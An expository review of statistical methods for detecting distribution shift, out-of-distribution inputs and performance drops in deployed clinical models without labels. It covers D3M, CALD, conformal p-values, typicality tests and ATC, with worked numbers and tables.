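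*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) develops *D3M*, a method that requires no training at the clinic. The hospital builds its model with a *Bayesian last layer*. An ordinary network gives each class one score and turns the scores into probabilities, whereas a Bayesian last layer gives each score a range of plausible values, described by a normal distribution. The model's usual prediction averages over that range.

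To measure disagreement, D3M draws 5,000 sets of scores for each group of patients, converts them into probabilities and draws a predicted class for each patient. It computes the share of patients whose drawn class differs from the usual prediction, and keeps the highest share among the 5,000 draws. The hospital repeats this on 1,000 random groups of its own held-out patients and stores the highest share from each. At the clinic, which needs only the model and these stored values, D3M does the same for the new patients and raises an alarm if their highest share reaches the chosen upper percentile of the stored values.

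The 5,000 draws are a weak substitute for 5,000 alternative models, because D3M draws each patient's class independently of the others. With the standard setting used for the heart and CIFAR data, the probability that a draw contradicts the model's prediction is one minus the model's probability for that prediction. If the model is 90% sure about each of 50 patients, the highest share of predictions contradicted in any draw will typically be about 14 out of 50. If it is 80% sure, the highest share will be about 21 out of 50. In practice, D3M therefore mostly tests whether the model has become less confident on average.

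The next table gives D3M's power and the standard deviation over ten runs, each of which trained, calibrated and tested a new model.

| Cases | UCI Heart Disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% ± 19 | 40% ± 10 | 89% ± 20 |
| 20 | 25% ± 28 | 45% ± 10 | 93% ± 5 |
| 50 | 69% ± 33 | 74% ± 12 | 99% ± 2 |
| 100 | 93% ± 10 | 91% ± 11 | 100% ± 0 |
| 200 | 99% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 100% ± 0 |

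On the heart data, average power fell when the sample grew from 10 to 20 patients, which is probably noise. A hospital that trained one such model could get a useful monitor or a nearly useless one. Detectron's standard errors look much smaller, but they measure only the uncertainty from using 100 test samples, not how much Detectron would vary if the deployed model were retrained.

Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with other methods is also uneven. Their table repeats Ginsberg and colleagues' figures for Detectron and the older tests, all at a 5% significance level, but they report using a 10% level in their own experiments. A higher level makes every test more powerful. With ten heart patients, D3M has 38% power and Detectron has 24%. If Detectron's statistic is roughly normal, 24% power at the 5% level corresponds to about 37% at the 10% level, so D3M's apparent advantage could come entirely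 from the difference in levels. The table also omits Detectron's entropy version, which reached 45% power at the 5% level.

Two other choices probably make D3M look better than it is. Nguyen and colleagues selected its settings partly for high power on the shifted data, which a hospital could not do without knowing what shift to expect. They also counted only runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on unshifted cases, and replaced the others. A hospital could check the false alarm rate in the same way before releasing a model, but it might have to train several models.

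They also tested D3M on hospital records from more than 200,000 internal medicine patients, with a model that predicted death within 14 days. When they applied a model built on data from before 2018 to later patients, its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included more and more patients over 85. Performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected the larger shifts. (The figures for these tests give a level of 5%, contrary to the text.)

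The results over time are encouraging because unnecessary alarms are a burden in a hospital. But each test used 200 patients, or four months' worth at the clinic, and the age shift was extreme, with a death rate of 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one.

The theory behind D3M gives less assurance than it appears to. Nguyen and colleagues set out to prove that, under certain conditions, more disagreement at the clinic implies more errors. One condition is that the disagreement rate must rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the two populations. But the disagreement rate is the probability of an event, so it can rise by no more than that distance, and the condition can never hold when the populations differ.

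### Newer versions

Several later papers change how the disagreeing models are produced. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) creates them by fine-tuning a model that generates network weights, then applies Detectron's test. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes a different disagreement loss and compares it with Detectron's on heart data with five levels of disease. With only two classes the two losses are equivalent, so the new one would make no difference to a clinic predicting whether a complication will occur.

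*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes CALD, a method designed for *tabular foundation models*. These networks are trained on millions of artificial datasets and can then predict a new patient's outcome from the patient's features and a hospital's labelled records, without further training. Retraining the whole model to differ from its original predictions would take a lot of computation and could make it worse, so CALD adjusts only the final part, for a small number of steps. It trains that part to predict the known outcomes of a few hospital patients, called anchors, while differing from the model's original predictions for the new patients.

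CALD signals a shift when the loss on the anchors is low after this training. If the new patients resemble the anchors, learning to contradict the predictions for the new patients interferes with learning the right answers for the anchors, so the anchor loss stays high. If they are very different, the two goals hardly conflict, so the anchor loss can be low. To set the alarm threshold, the hospital runs the same procedure on K groups of its own patients and takes the 5th percentile of their anchor losses. The false alarm rate is then at most 5% plus 1/(K + 1), or about 6% with 100 groups.

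On 14 datasets, CALD matched or outperformed 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and had the best trade-off when harmless shifts were included. But its main results used learning rates chosen using known shifted data, so the limit on false alarms does not apply to them. The theorem that anchor loss falls under a shift applies only to very large shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues checked it. They still measured less interference under shift on nine of the ten, which supports the explanation.

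### When disagreement misleads

Disagreement depends on which models the search includes. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points whose true labels follow a curved boundary. If the search includes only straight boundaries, all those that fit the training data give much the same answers elsewhere, so the test finds no disagreement even where they are all wrong. With very flexible boundaries, it finds disagreement close to the training data, including where f may be right. Ginsberg and colleagues argue that a model too simple for its task would often perform badly at the hospital too, and so never reach a clinic. That reduces the concern, but a model can be good enough for the hospital's mix of patients and still too simple for the clinic's.

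Large neural networks create the opposite problem, because with enough training they can disagree with f on any small set of cases. In an experiment with 100 images, the disagreement rates on shifted and unshifted sets differed most after about 50 training steps. With much longer training, both rates approached 100% and the test became useless. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when disagreement on hospital data reaches about 50%. The hospital can choose the stopping point with its own data, but it must then use the same procedure at the clinic.

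The most serious failure occurs when every plausible model makes the same mistake. If the clinic's early treatment improves its patients' outcomes, a second model trained on hospital outcomes will overestimate their risk just as the deployed model does. Because the inputs have not changed, the expected disagreement rate stays the same. Label shift can be almost as hard to detect when it barely changes the inputs, as in the earlier blood-marker example.

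A change in the mix of familiar patients may also go undetected. The hospital's records probably determine most predictions for people over 65, so a larger share of older patients at the clinic would raise disagreement only if those patients were harder to classify. Missing the change may be desirable when the model works equally well at all ages, but a clinic that wanted to know whether its population was different would do better to test for a change in age.

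Acting on a correct alarm can still be unfair. Ginsberg and colleagues report that Detectron quickly raised an alarm when a model trained on light-skinned celebrities received pictures of people with darker skin. Withdrawing the model would protect those people from its errors but would also deny them its benefits. When the problem comes from unrepresentative training data, Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning and recommend collecting more diverse data, even if that costs more.

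### Testable learning

Related theoretical work examines when a learner can guarantee its accuracy on a new population without seeing any outcomes there. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, set two requirements, each of which must hold with high probability. If the learner accepts the new population, its error there must be at most ε. If the new population is the same as the training population, the learner must accept it. The second requirement rules out the trivial solution of rejecting every population. Detectron, in contrast, does not bound the model's error when it raises no alarm.

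One of their methods uses disagreement directly. Suppose the true rule is a straight boundary through the centre of the data. The training cases determine its direction almost exactly, leaving a thin wedge of inputs that the remaining possible boundaries classify differently. The learner counts how many new cases fall in that wedge and rejects the population if there are too many. When the boundary need not pass through the centre, this method alone can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features.

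Another method compares *moments*, which are averages of the features, their powers and their products. If enough moments match, any rule that simple polynomials approximate closely will perform about as well on the new population as on the old. But a record with 20 features has 230 moments up to the second degree and 10,625 up to the fourth, so 50 patients would be far too few to estimate them.

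The guarantees make no assumptions about the new inputs, but most require the training inputs to follow a normal distribution or to consist of independent, evenly balanced yes-or-no features, and hospital records meet neither condition. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach from yes-or-no to numerical outcomes and gives the first efficient algorithms for broad classes of such problems, including learning neural networks.

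When no classifier is perfect, the guarantee also depends on λ (unrelated to Detectron's weight), the smallest sum of training and deployment error that any single classifier in the class can achieve. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner of this kind can guarantee an error below the order of λ. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives guarantees for PQ learning that also depend on λ. Since λ depends on outcomes at the clinic, unlabelled records are not enough to determine it. A large concept shift makes λ large, because no single classifier can then be accurate at both sites.

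*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without assumptions about the training distribution, deciding whether to accept or reject a whole clinic is computationally equivalent to deciding which of its patients the model can handle. If a learner rejects a population after seeing m cases, its decision can be turned into a rule that tells individual cases from the two sites apart slightly better than chance, by an amount of order 1/m. The paper's algorithm combines many such rules to divide the inputs into regions. It abstains in regions where nearly all the cases come from the new site, and uses the learner's predictions in regions where the learner accepts.

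Because of the equivalence, known obstacles to PQ learning also apply here. Even for linear classifiers, an efficient method that worked for every training distribution would solve a decades-old open problem in learning theory. Klivans and colleagues found a way around this for linear classifiers by giving the learner the correct label of any training-type input it chooses, before it sees the new cases. A radiologist could perhaps label an image chosen this way, but nobody can look up whether a hypothetical patient would have had a complication within six months.

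## Can a single input be judged out-of-distribution?

A detector can recognise a single out-of-distribution (OoD) input that lies far from all the training data, as a record from a very different hospital system often does. For inputs closer to the training data, the best detectors often do little better than chance. OoD inputs are also usually rare, so most of the alarms from even a good detector can be false.

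### Five scores for one input

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score is extreme enough. With only one patient, there is no average to compare, so the decision depends entirely on that patient's score.

The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, the probability that the deployed model gives to its most likely class. A low score suggests that the input is OoD. If the clinic's model estimates a patient's risk at 2%, the score is 98%. If it estimates 50%, the score is 50%, the lowest possible. But the second patient may be ordinary and just hard to predict.

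The *energy* score uses the network's raw outputs, or logits, from which it computes the probabilities. With a logit z_c for each class c, the energy is

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(z_c),

and a higher energy suggests an OoD input. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their size. Logits of 10 and 5 give the same maximum probability as logits of 5 and 0, 99.3%, but the energies are about −10 and −5.

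The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the network's features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the usual version as

D²(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

where e(x) is the input's feature vector, μ_c is the average feature vector of the training cases in class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The covariance matrix accounts for how features vary together. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9. A patient two standard deviations above average on both is at a distance of about 2.1. A patient two standard deviations above on one and two below on the other is at a distance of 8.9, because that combination almost never occurs in training.

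A *density* score comes from a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs. The detector flags an input if the model assigns it a low probability density p(x).

*Ensemble disagreement* is the extent to which the predictions of the models in an ordinary ensemble differ. A common measure is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If two models both estimate a risk of 50%, the disagreement is zero. If one estimates 1% and the other 99%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement is 0.64. A weakness of this score is that models trained on more data make more similar predictions, even for strange inputs. Li and colleagues used a related Bayesian method to detect images from unknown classes, and it performed worse as the training set grew.

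### Why density misleads

Density can fail completely as a score, even though it seems the most natural of these. Glow, a generative network, was trained on the photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, but it gives a higher density to photographs of house numbers than to its training images. Yet it never generates anything that looks like a house number. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that this happens because typical samples from a high-dimensional distribution do not lie where its density is highest.

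Suppose a patient's record has 100 independent laboratory values, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The probability density is highest for a patient who is exactly average on every value. But real patients deviate from the average on each value, and the squared deviations add up to about 100, so nearly all patients lie at a distance of about 10 from the average. The density at the average is e^50 times the density at that distance, but the probability of a patient lying within a distance of 5 is less than one in ten trillion, because the region near the centre has so little volume. A perfectly average record would therefore be very suspicious, yet a detector that flags only low-density inputs would never flag it.

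Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that p(x) alone does not determine whether an input is OoD. By Bayes' rule, that depends on the ratio p(x | OoD) / p(x). In their example, ordinary values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and OoD values follow one with mean 2 and the same spread. A detector that uses the exact density of ordinary values has an AUROC of 0.86. One that uses a badly wrong density, with its mean far below zero, has an AUROC of 0.92 because it assigns lower density to higher values. Density also depends on the choice of scale, so taking the logarithm of a laboratory value can change which patients look least probable.

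### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues' remedy is to flag inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. For a batch of M inputs, their test computes

| (1/M) Σ_m −log p(x_m) − H |,

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. To set the threshold, it draws many random batches of M inputs from held-out data and finds the value that only 1% of them exceed.

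The table shows how often the test flagged batches of only foreign images. PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder (VAE) are two other kinds of generative network.

| Model and its training images | Foreign images | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Handwritten digits | 56% | 100% | 100% |
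| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, clothing | Handwritten digits | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| VAE, clothing | Letters | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

False alarm rates were between 1% and 5%. The tests often detected the shift with ten images but usually missed it with two. Results depended heavily on the generative model. PixelCNN gave letters almost exactly the same densities as clothing, so no test on those densities could tell them apart. With the VAE, the same letters were easy to detect from two images. MMD, which compares more than the densities, detected the letters every time with PixelCNN and ten images.

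A t-test on the log densities did about as well as the typicality test in most of these comparisons, so most of the benefit seems to come from checking for log densities that are too high as well as too low. Every input in these batches was out-of-distribution, whereas one unusual patient among a clinic's 50 would hardly change the average log density.

### Conformal p-values

None of these scores comes with a natural threshold. A *conformal p-value* turns any of them into a probability by comparing the new input with n reference cases that played no part in training the score:

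p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as extreme as the new one) / (n + 1).

If the hospital sets aside 999 reference patients and 19 of them have scores at least as extreme as a new clinic patient's, the new patient's p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 2%. If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the reference patients, their score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the probability of a p-value of t or less is at most t. This holds even if the score is poor at distinguishing out-of-distribution patients, though a poor score reduces the test's power to detect them.

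The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of reference cases. With 19 reference cases, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05, so a patient unlike anyone the hospital has seen gets the same p-value as one who is slightly more extreme than those 19. A p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999 reference cases.

The guarantee is also an average over all the reference sets the hospital might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens with one particular set, which is all the hospital has. If 19 cases define a 5% threshold, there is a 14% chance that the true false alarm rate is above 10%. With 999 cases, the true rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%. The paper's adjusted p-values are valid for at least a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%, but they are larger than the unadjusted ones.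 With 1,000 reference cases, one such adjustment raises the smallest p-value from about 0.001 to about 0.0046.

*ConfHit* (2026), which uses conformal p-values to assess generated designs, states that they rely on *exchangeability*, the same interchangeability of cases that permutation tests need. If the clinic's whole population has shifted, its patients are not exchangeable with the hospital's. Small p-values will then be too common, which a set of p-values can reveal even though no single patient is unusual.

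### Combining ten p-values

*Fisher's method* combines m p-values into the statistic −2 Σ log pᵢ. If the p-values are independent and nothing has shifted, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. For ten patients, the 5% threshold is 31.4. If each of the ten has a p-value of 0.2, none is remarkable alone, but the statistic is 32.2 and the batch triggers an alarm.

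Fisher's method suits a small change in many patients. If one patient has a p-value of 0.001 and the other nine have 0.5, the statistic is 26.3, which is too low to raise an alarm. A Bonferroni test would raise one, because 0.001 is below 0.05/10. The clinic faces the same choice between a sum and a maximum when it tests many features.

The p-values are not quite independent, because they all use the same reference cases. If those happen to have unusually low scores, every new patient looks strange. Bates and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate of Fisher's method then rises with γ = m/n, the ratio of new cases to reference cases. In large samples, an intended rate of 5% becomes about 12% when the two groups are equal in size and 20.5% when there are three times as many new cases. Their correction raises the alarm only if

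[ −2 Σ log pᵢ + 2m(√(1 + γ) − 1) ] / √(1 + γ)

exceeds the usual threshold. For ten patients this hardly matters with 999 reference cases. With 49, the uncorrected statistic has to exceed 32.5, so ten p-values of 0.2 would no longer trigger an alarm.

### When strange inputs are rare

Suppose 1% of inputs are out-of-distribution (OoD), and a detector catches 95% of them with a 5% false alarm rate. Among 10,000 patients, it flags 95 of the 100 who are OoD and 495 of the 9,900 who are not, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. A clinic that sees 50 patients a month would get about three alarms a month and a correct one roughly every two months. A doctor who has to review every flagged case may soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

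Tightening the threshold helps more than catching the last few OoD patients. If a stricter threshold flagged 0.1% of ordinary patients and still caught 60% of OoD ones, 86% of flagged patients would be OoD. A conformal p-value can reach that threshold only if the hospital sets aside at least 999 patients.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* adapts the threshold to the batch. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, and flags the patients with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this limits the expected proportion of ordinary patients among those flagged to q, even though the p-values are computed from the same reference cases. With 50 patients and q = 10%, a patient can be the only one flagged if their p-value is at most 0.002, which requires at least 499 reference cases.

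The share of alarms that are right in the long run can still be below 90%, because the procedure counts a month without alarms as having no errors. If 1% of patients are OoD, about 60% of months have no OoD patients, and each of those months can have up to a 10% chance of a false alarm.

### Can a detector be learned from ordinary cases alone?

Most detectors learn only from ordinary cases, since nobody knows what OoD inputs will look like. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues studied when this can work in principle. They called OoD detection *learnable* if some algorithm, given enough ordinary data, can get as close as desired to the best available detector, whichever distribution in the family under consideration the OoD inputs come from.

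Judging whether a single input is OoD is generally impossible if ordinary and OoD inputs can overlap. Suppose a laboratory value varies widely among a hospital's patients, and patients from elsewhere have values within the same range. The best detector flags high values if these patients from elsewhere mostly have high values, and low values if they mostly have low ones. The hospital's records are the same either way, so an algorithm that sees only those records returns the same detector, which must do worse than the best one in at least one case.

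An algorithm can learn to detect OoD inputs if they never overlap with ordinary ones, but the conditions are demanding. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, in a simplified setting with finitely many possible inputs, the algorithm must be able to choose almost any rule for separating the two. It could then accept exactly the inputs it had already seen. But 20 yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations, so even data from 50,000 patients could leave many ordinary combinations unseen.

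These theorems are less discouraging than they may seem, because their conditions do not always hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also point out that detection works reasonably well despite the pessimistic theory. When they let the required sample size vary from problem to problem, instead of requiring one size to be enough for all, several of the negative results become positive. This advances the theory but does little to help a hospital decide whether it has enough records.

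### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues also argue that detectors built from a classifier don't measure whether an input comes from another distribution. Softmax and energy scores reflect uncertainty about which known class fits the input, and Mahalanobis distance reflects whether the input's features are unusual. Training a network to distinguish cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn features that separate dogs from both, so it may classify a dog as a truck with high confidence.

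In one experiment, a network trained on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown images of dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.54. Larger experiments tested how much information the features contained by training a classifier directly on the features of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. Even with a very large pretrained network, this classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult set, and no score computed from those features could be expected to do better.

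Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Choosing the most useful features for a particular foreign set improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one set made detection worse on others, and a hospital cannot choose them without knowing what kinds of inputs it will receive.

Scores based on logits had a different problem, because the models also had low confidence on photographs from the training distribution that contained several objects. Averaged across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images also accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution ones. If 1% of inputs were out-of-distribution, at most about 7% of the images such a detector flagged would be out-of-distribution.

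Training on examples of OoD images helped with most new classes but reduced the model's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the OoD images resembled the examples used in training.

One reply is that some reported failures come from faulty benchmarks. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a document detector with an AUROC of 0.33, well below chance. The benchmark labelled memos as out-of-distribution, but the training data included memos, so the detector's scores correctly marked them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.91. A check of 24 standard benchmark pairs found no sign that this error is widespread.

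Balachandran presents this work as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, and its other main result supports that argument. In 19 corrected settings, a classifier trained with examples of the foreign class had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector trained without such examples matched it. Li and colleagues' argument shows that a classifier's outputs and features cannot reveal every kind of OoD input. But the scores can still be useful, because an input far from the training data often has unusual features.

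### Results on medical data

In hospital records, detectors identify distant OoD inputs much better than nearby ones. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 detectors on two collections of intensive-care records, eICU and MIMIC-IV. When the detectors were trained on one collection and the other was treated as OoD, the best had an AUROC of nearly 1. When they were trained on patients over 70 and younger patients were treated as OoD, no detector exceeded 0.52 on eICU or 0.57 on MIMIC-IV.

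Some scores did worse than chance. For a standard neural network trained on MIMIC-IV, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.13 for detecting eICU patients, because the network was more confident about them than about MIMIC-IV patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also multiplied one measurement by 10, 100 or 1,000, as an error in units might. On eICU, the same score's AUROC was 0.41 for the tenfold error, 0.27 for the hundredfold error and 0.14 for the thousandfold error. The best detectors reached 0.84 for the tenfold error and 0.92 for the thousandfold error. Checking that each value is physically plausible would probably catch most of the largest errors.

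Scores based on features also work better on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 methods on 14 datasets. The table gives the AUROC for out-of-distribution images that are similar to the training images, such as tissue from another type of cancer or surgery with other instruments. ViM combines features with logits, and the method in the last row combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network.

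| Score | Tissue samples | Surgical video | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| ViM | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the last row may be misleading. The method sets its weights using examples of OoD images, and it seems to detect mainly changes in scanners and staining. It was much less accurate on a different tumour type from the same scanner and institution. The surgical videos show why softmax scores fail. When the model identified a grasping instrument, its average confidence was 79% on familiar video and 94% on video of robotic instruments that were not in its training data. On ordinary photographs, by contrast, scores based on logits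 tend to do better than those based on features, so a method's success there doesn't reliably predict how well it will work in a hospital.

Feature-based scores also detect some unfamiliar inputs less well than others. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 40 methods on images with unfamiliar marks. For a model that classifies reddish skin lesions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Most methods were better at detecting marks that resembled the features the model had learned to use. The marks that were harder to detect still reduced the model's accuracy, black ink by 9 percentage points and purple ink by 20.

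To test the cause, they darkened the hearts in a set of chest X-rays and retrained the model. The original model's detector had been better at finding bright squares added to the images, and the new one was better at finding dark squares. A likely explanation is that colour varies a lot in the training data, and Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which features vary a lot. Removing the features most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap, but varying the colours during training did not reliably do so.

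The most recent tabular results come from *CCD* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which studied tabular foundation models on data from new *entities*, such as sellers on a website. These would correspond to new hospitals or clinics. A detector should accept a familiar kind of case from a new entity and flag only an unknown kind. But most benchmarks split their data at random, so the same entities appear in training and test data. When the ordinary test cases came from new entities instead, AUROC fell by 5 to 16 percentage points for all eight detectors tested. In one dataset, the model's median confidence was 98% for familiar entities, 51% for known classes from new entities and 76% for a class it had never seen.

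Their method, CCD, removes one group of entities at a time from the data the model uses for its predictions, then scores that group as if it were new. These scores show what is normal for a new entity and replace the usual reference scores. On 14 datasets, CCD was the best of 17 detectors, with an AUROC 7.4 percentage points above that of a carefully tuned nearest-neighbour method. The tests were designed with web services in mind, but a hospital with several sites could similarly leave out one site at a time. A hospital with only one site cannot tell from its reference scores how much of a clinic patient's strangeness comes from the patient and how much from the move to the clinic.

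## How can harmful shifts be told from harmless ones without labels?

Telling a harmful shift from a harmless one without labels requires an assumption about how outcomes at the new site relate to inputs. If the assumption holds, the model's probabilities can give a useful estimate of its accuracy there, although with 50 patients the estimate is often uncertain by ten percentage points or more. If the assumption fails, the estimate can be badly wrong even when its margin of error is small.

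### Identical inputs, different outcomes

Suppose two clinics send the hospital identical sets of patient records, without outcomes. The model's predictions are accurate at the first clinic, but the second treats patients early and prevents half the complications the model predicts. Any method that uses only the records and the model will give the same answer for both clinics about whether the shift is harmful, so it must be wrong about at least one. More patients don't help, since a million records from each clinic could also be identical.

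In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this. Suppose an analyst knows the hospital's joint distribution and the clinic's input distribution exactly. The analyst can work out any given classifier's accuracy at the clinic only if the assumptions leave a single possible P(y | x) there.

Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough to judge harm without labels, but the two assumptions can give different answers from the same data. In the earlier blood-marker example, 21.6% of clinic patients have a raised marker. Under label shift, 11% of those patients will have a complication, and the clinic's overall rate is 4%. Under covariate shift, 25% of them will, and the overall rate is 9.5%. If the model flags everyone with a raised marker, either one flag in nine is correct or one in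 four, and the clinic can't tell which from its records.

The choice of assumption also affects how many patients the clinic needs. Suppose only the age mix has changed, and the model is right for 90% of the hospital's younger patients and 75% of those over 65. Its overall accuracy at the hospital is 84%. If 30 of the clinic's 50 patients are over 65, its estimated accuracy there is 81%. The standard error is only about one percentage point, because the accuracy for each age group is calculated from the hospital's plentiful labels. When many features change, the analyst has to weight each hospital record by how much more common similar records are at the clinic, and 50 patients are too few to estimate those weights well.

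Under label shift, the analyst has to estimate the new outcome rate r. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton et al., 2018), which introduced BBSD, estimates r from the model's known error rates. In the blood-marker example, 0.6r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.216, so r is 4%. But with 50 patients, the standard error of r is about 15 percentage points, so the clinic could hardly distinguish a rate of 4% from one of 30%.

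Some methods relax these assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the outcome and a few features to shift together, and shows that the data can still determine performance under certain conditions. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, handle covariate shift when the hospital recorded outcomes for only some patients, for example because doctors tested only those who looked ill. On eICU records, their estimates were closer to the model's true performance than estimates from methods that handled only one of the two problems. Neither approach would reveal the clinic's early treatment. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes, performance estimation commonly assumes that P(y | x) has stayed the same.

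### Confidence as an estimate of accuracy

A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often it is right. For example, when it is 80% confident, it should be right about 80% of the time. The average confidence of a calibrated model is therefore an estimate of its accuracy. But this estimate requires the model to be calibrated at the clinic, and networks calibrated on their training population rarely stay calibrated elsewhere.

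*Difference of confidences* allows for some miscalibration. It estimates accuracy at the new site by subtracting the fall in average confidence from the accuracy measured at the hospital. If accuracy at the hospital is 90% and average confidence falls from 95% there to 89% at the new site, the estimate is 84%. This is correct if the model is equally overconfident at both sites.

Garg and colleagues' method, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), instead learns a confidence threshold. If the model is wrong about 10% of held-out hospital patients, ATC finds the confidence level that 10% of them fall below. It then estimates the model's error rate at the clinic as the share of clinic patients below that level. The table gives the average error of each method's accuracy estimates, in percentage points, after recalibration on data from the training distribution.

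| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, reproduced photographs | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, reproduced photographs | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Living things, new kinds within each class | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds within each class | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC did best throughout, but its errors were large when the test images showed kinds of animals or objects missing from the training data. The likely reason, according to *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz, 2023), is that softmax confidence is a poor guide to cases unlike any the model has seen, which is also a problem when judging single strange inputs.

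Garg and colleagues also construct a simple case in which ATC fails. A classifier uses one feature that truly predicts the outcome and another that only happens to correlate with it. If that correlation weakens, accuracy falls and ATC correctly estimates the drop. If the extreme values of the predictive feature disappear instead, ATC overestimates accuracy. At the clinic, this might happen if the sickest patients went straight to the hospital.

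With few patients, chance adds to these errors. If nine of the clinic's 50 patients fall below the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 82%, with a 95% interval from about 71% to 93%. With ten patients, each one accounts for ten percentage points of the estimate. Average confidence varies less from sample to sample because it uses each patient's confidence score rather than a yes or no. A larger sample doesn't correct the error from miscalibration, though.

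### Estimating the whole confusion matrix

Accuracy is a poor measure when the outcome is rare. If 4% of patients have a complication, a model that never flags anyone is 96% accurate. Doctors need to know how many of the flagged patients will have a complication and how many complications the model will miss. Both figures come from the *confusion matrix*, the counts of correct and incorrect predictions for patients with and without a complication.

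*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to estimate this matrix. The simplest assumes the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the model flags 12 of the clinic's 50 patients, with an average risk of 25%, and the other 38 have an average risk of 5%. This method would estimate three true and nine false positives among the flagged patients, and about two missed complications among the rest. The model would therefore catch roughly 60% of complications. The paper's own versions apply ATC or difference of confidences separately to flagged and unflagged patients, so each group has its own threshold or correction.

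Flühmann and colleagues trained models to find three conditions on chest X-rays from one of three large collections, then tested them on all three collections. Estimates of accuracy were off by less than one percentage point on average on the collection used for training and by about five points on the other two. The version with two ATC thresholds did best overall. Taking the models' probabilities at face value gave very poor estimates of the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

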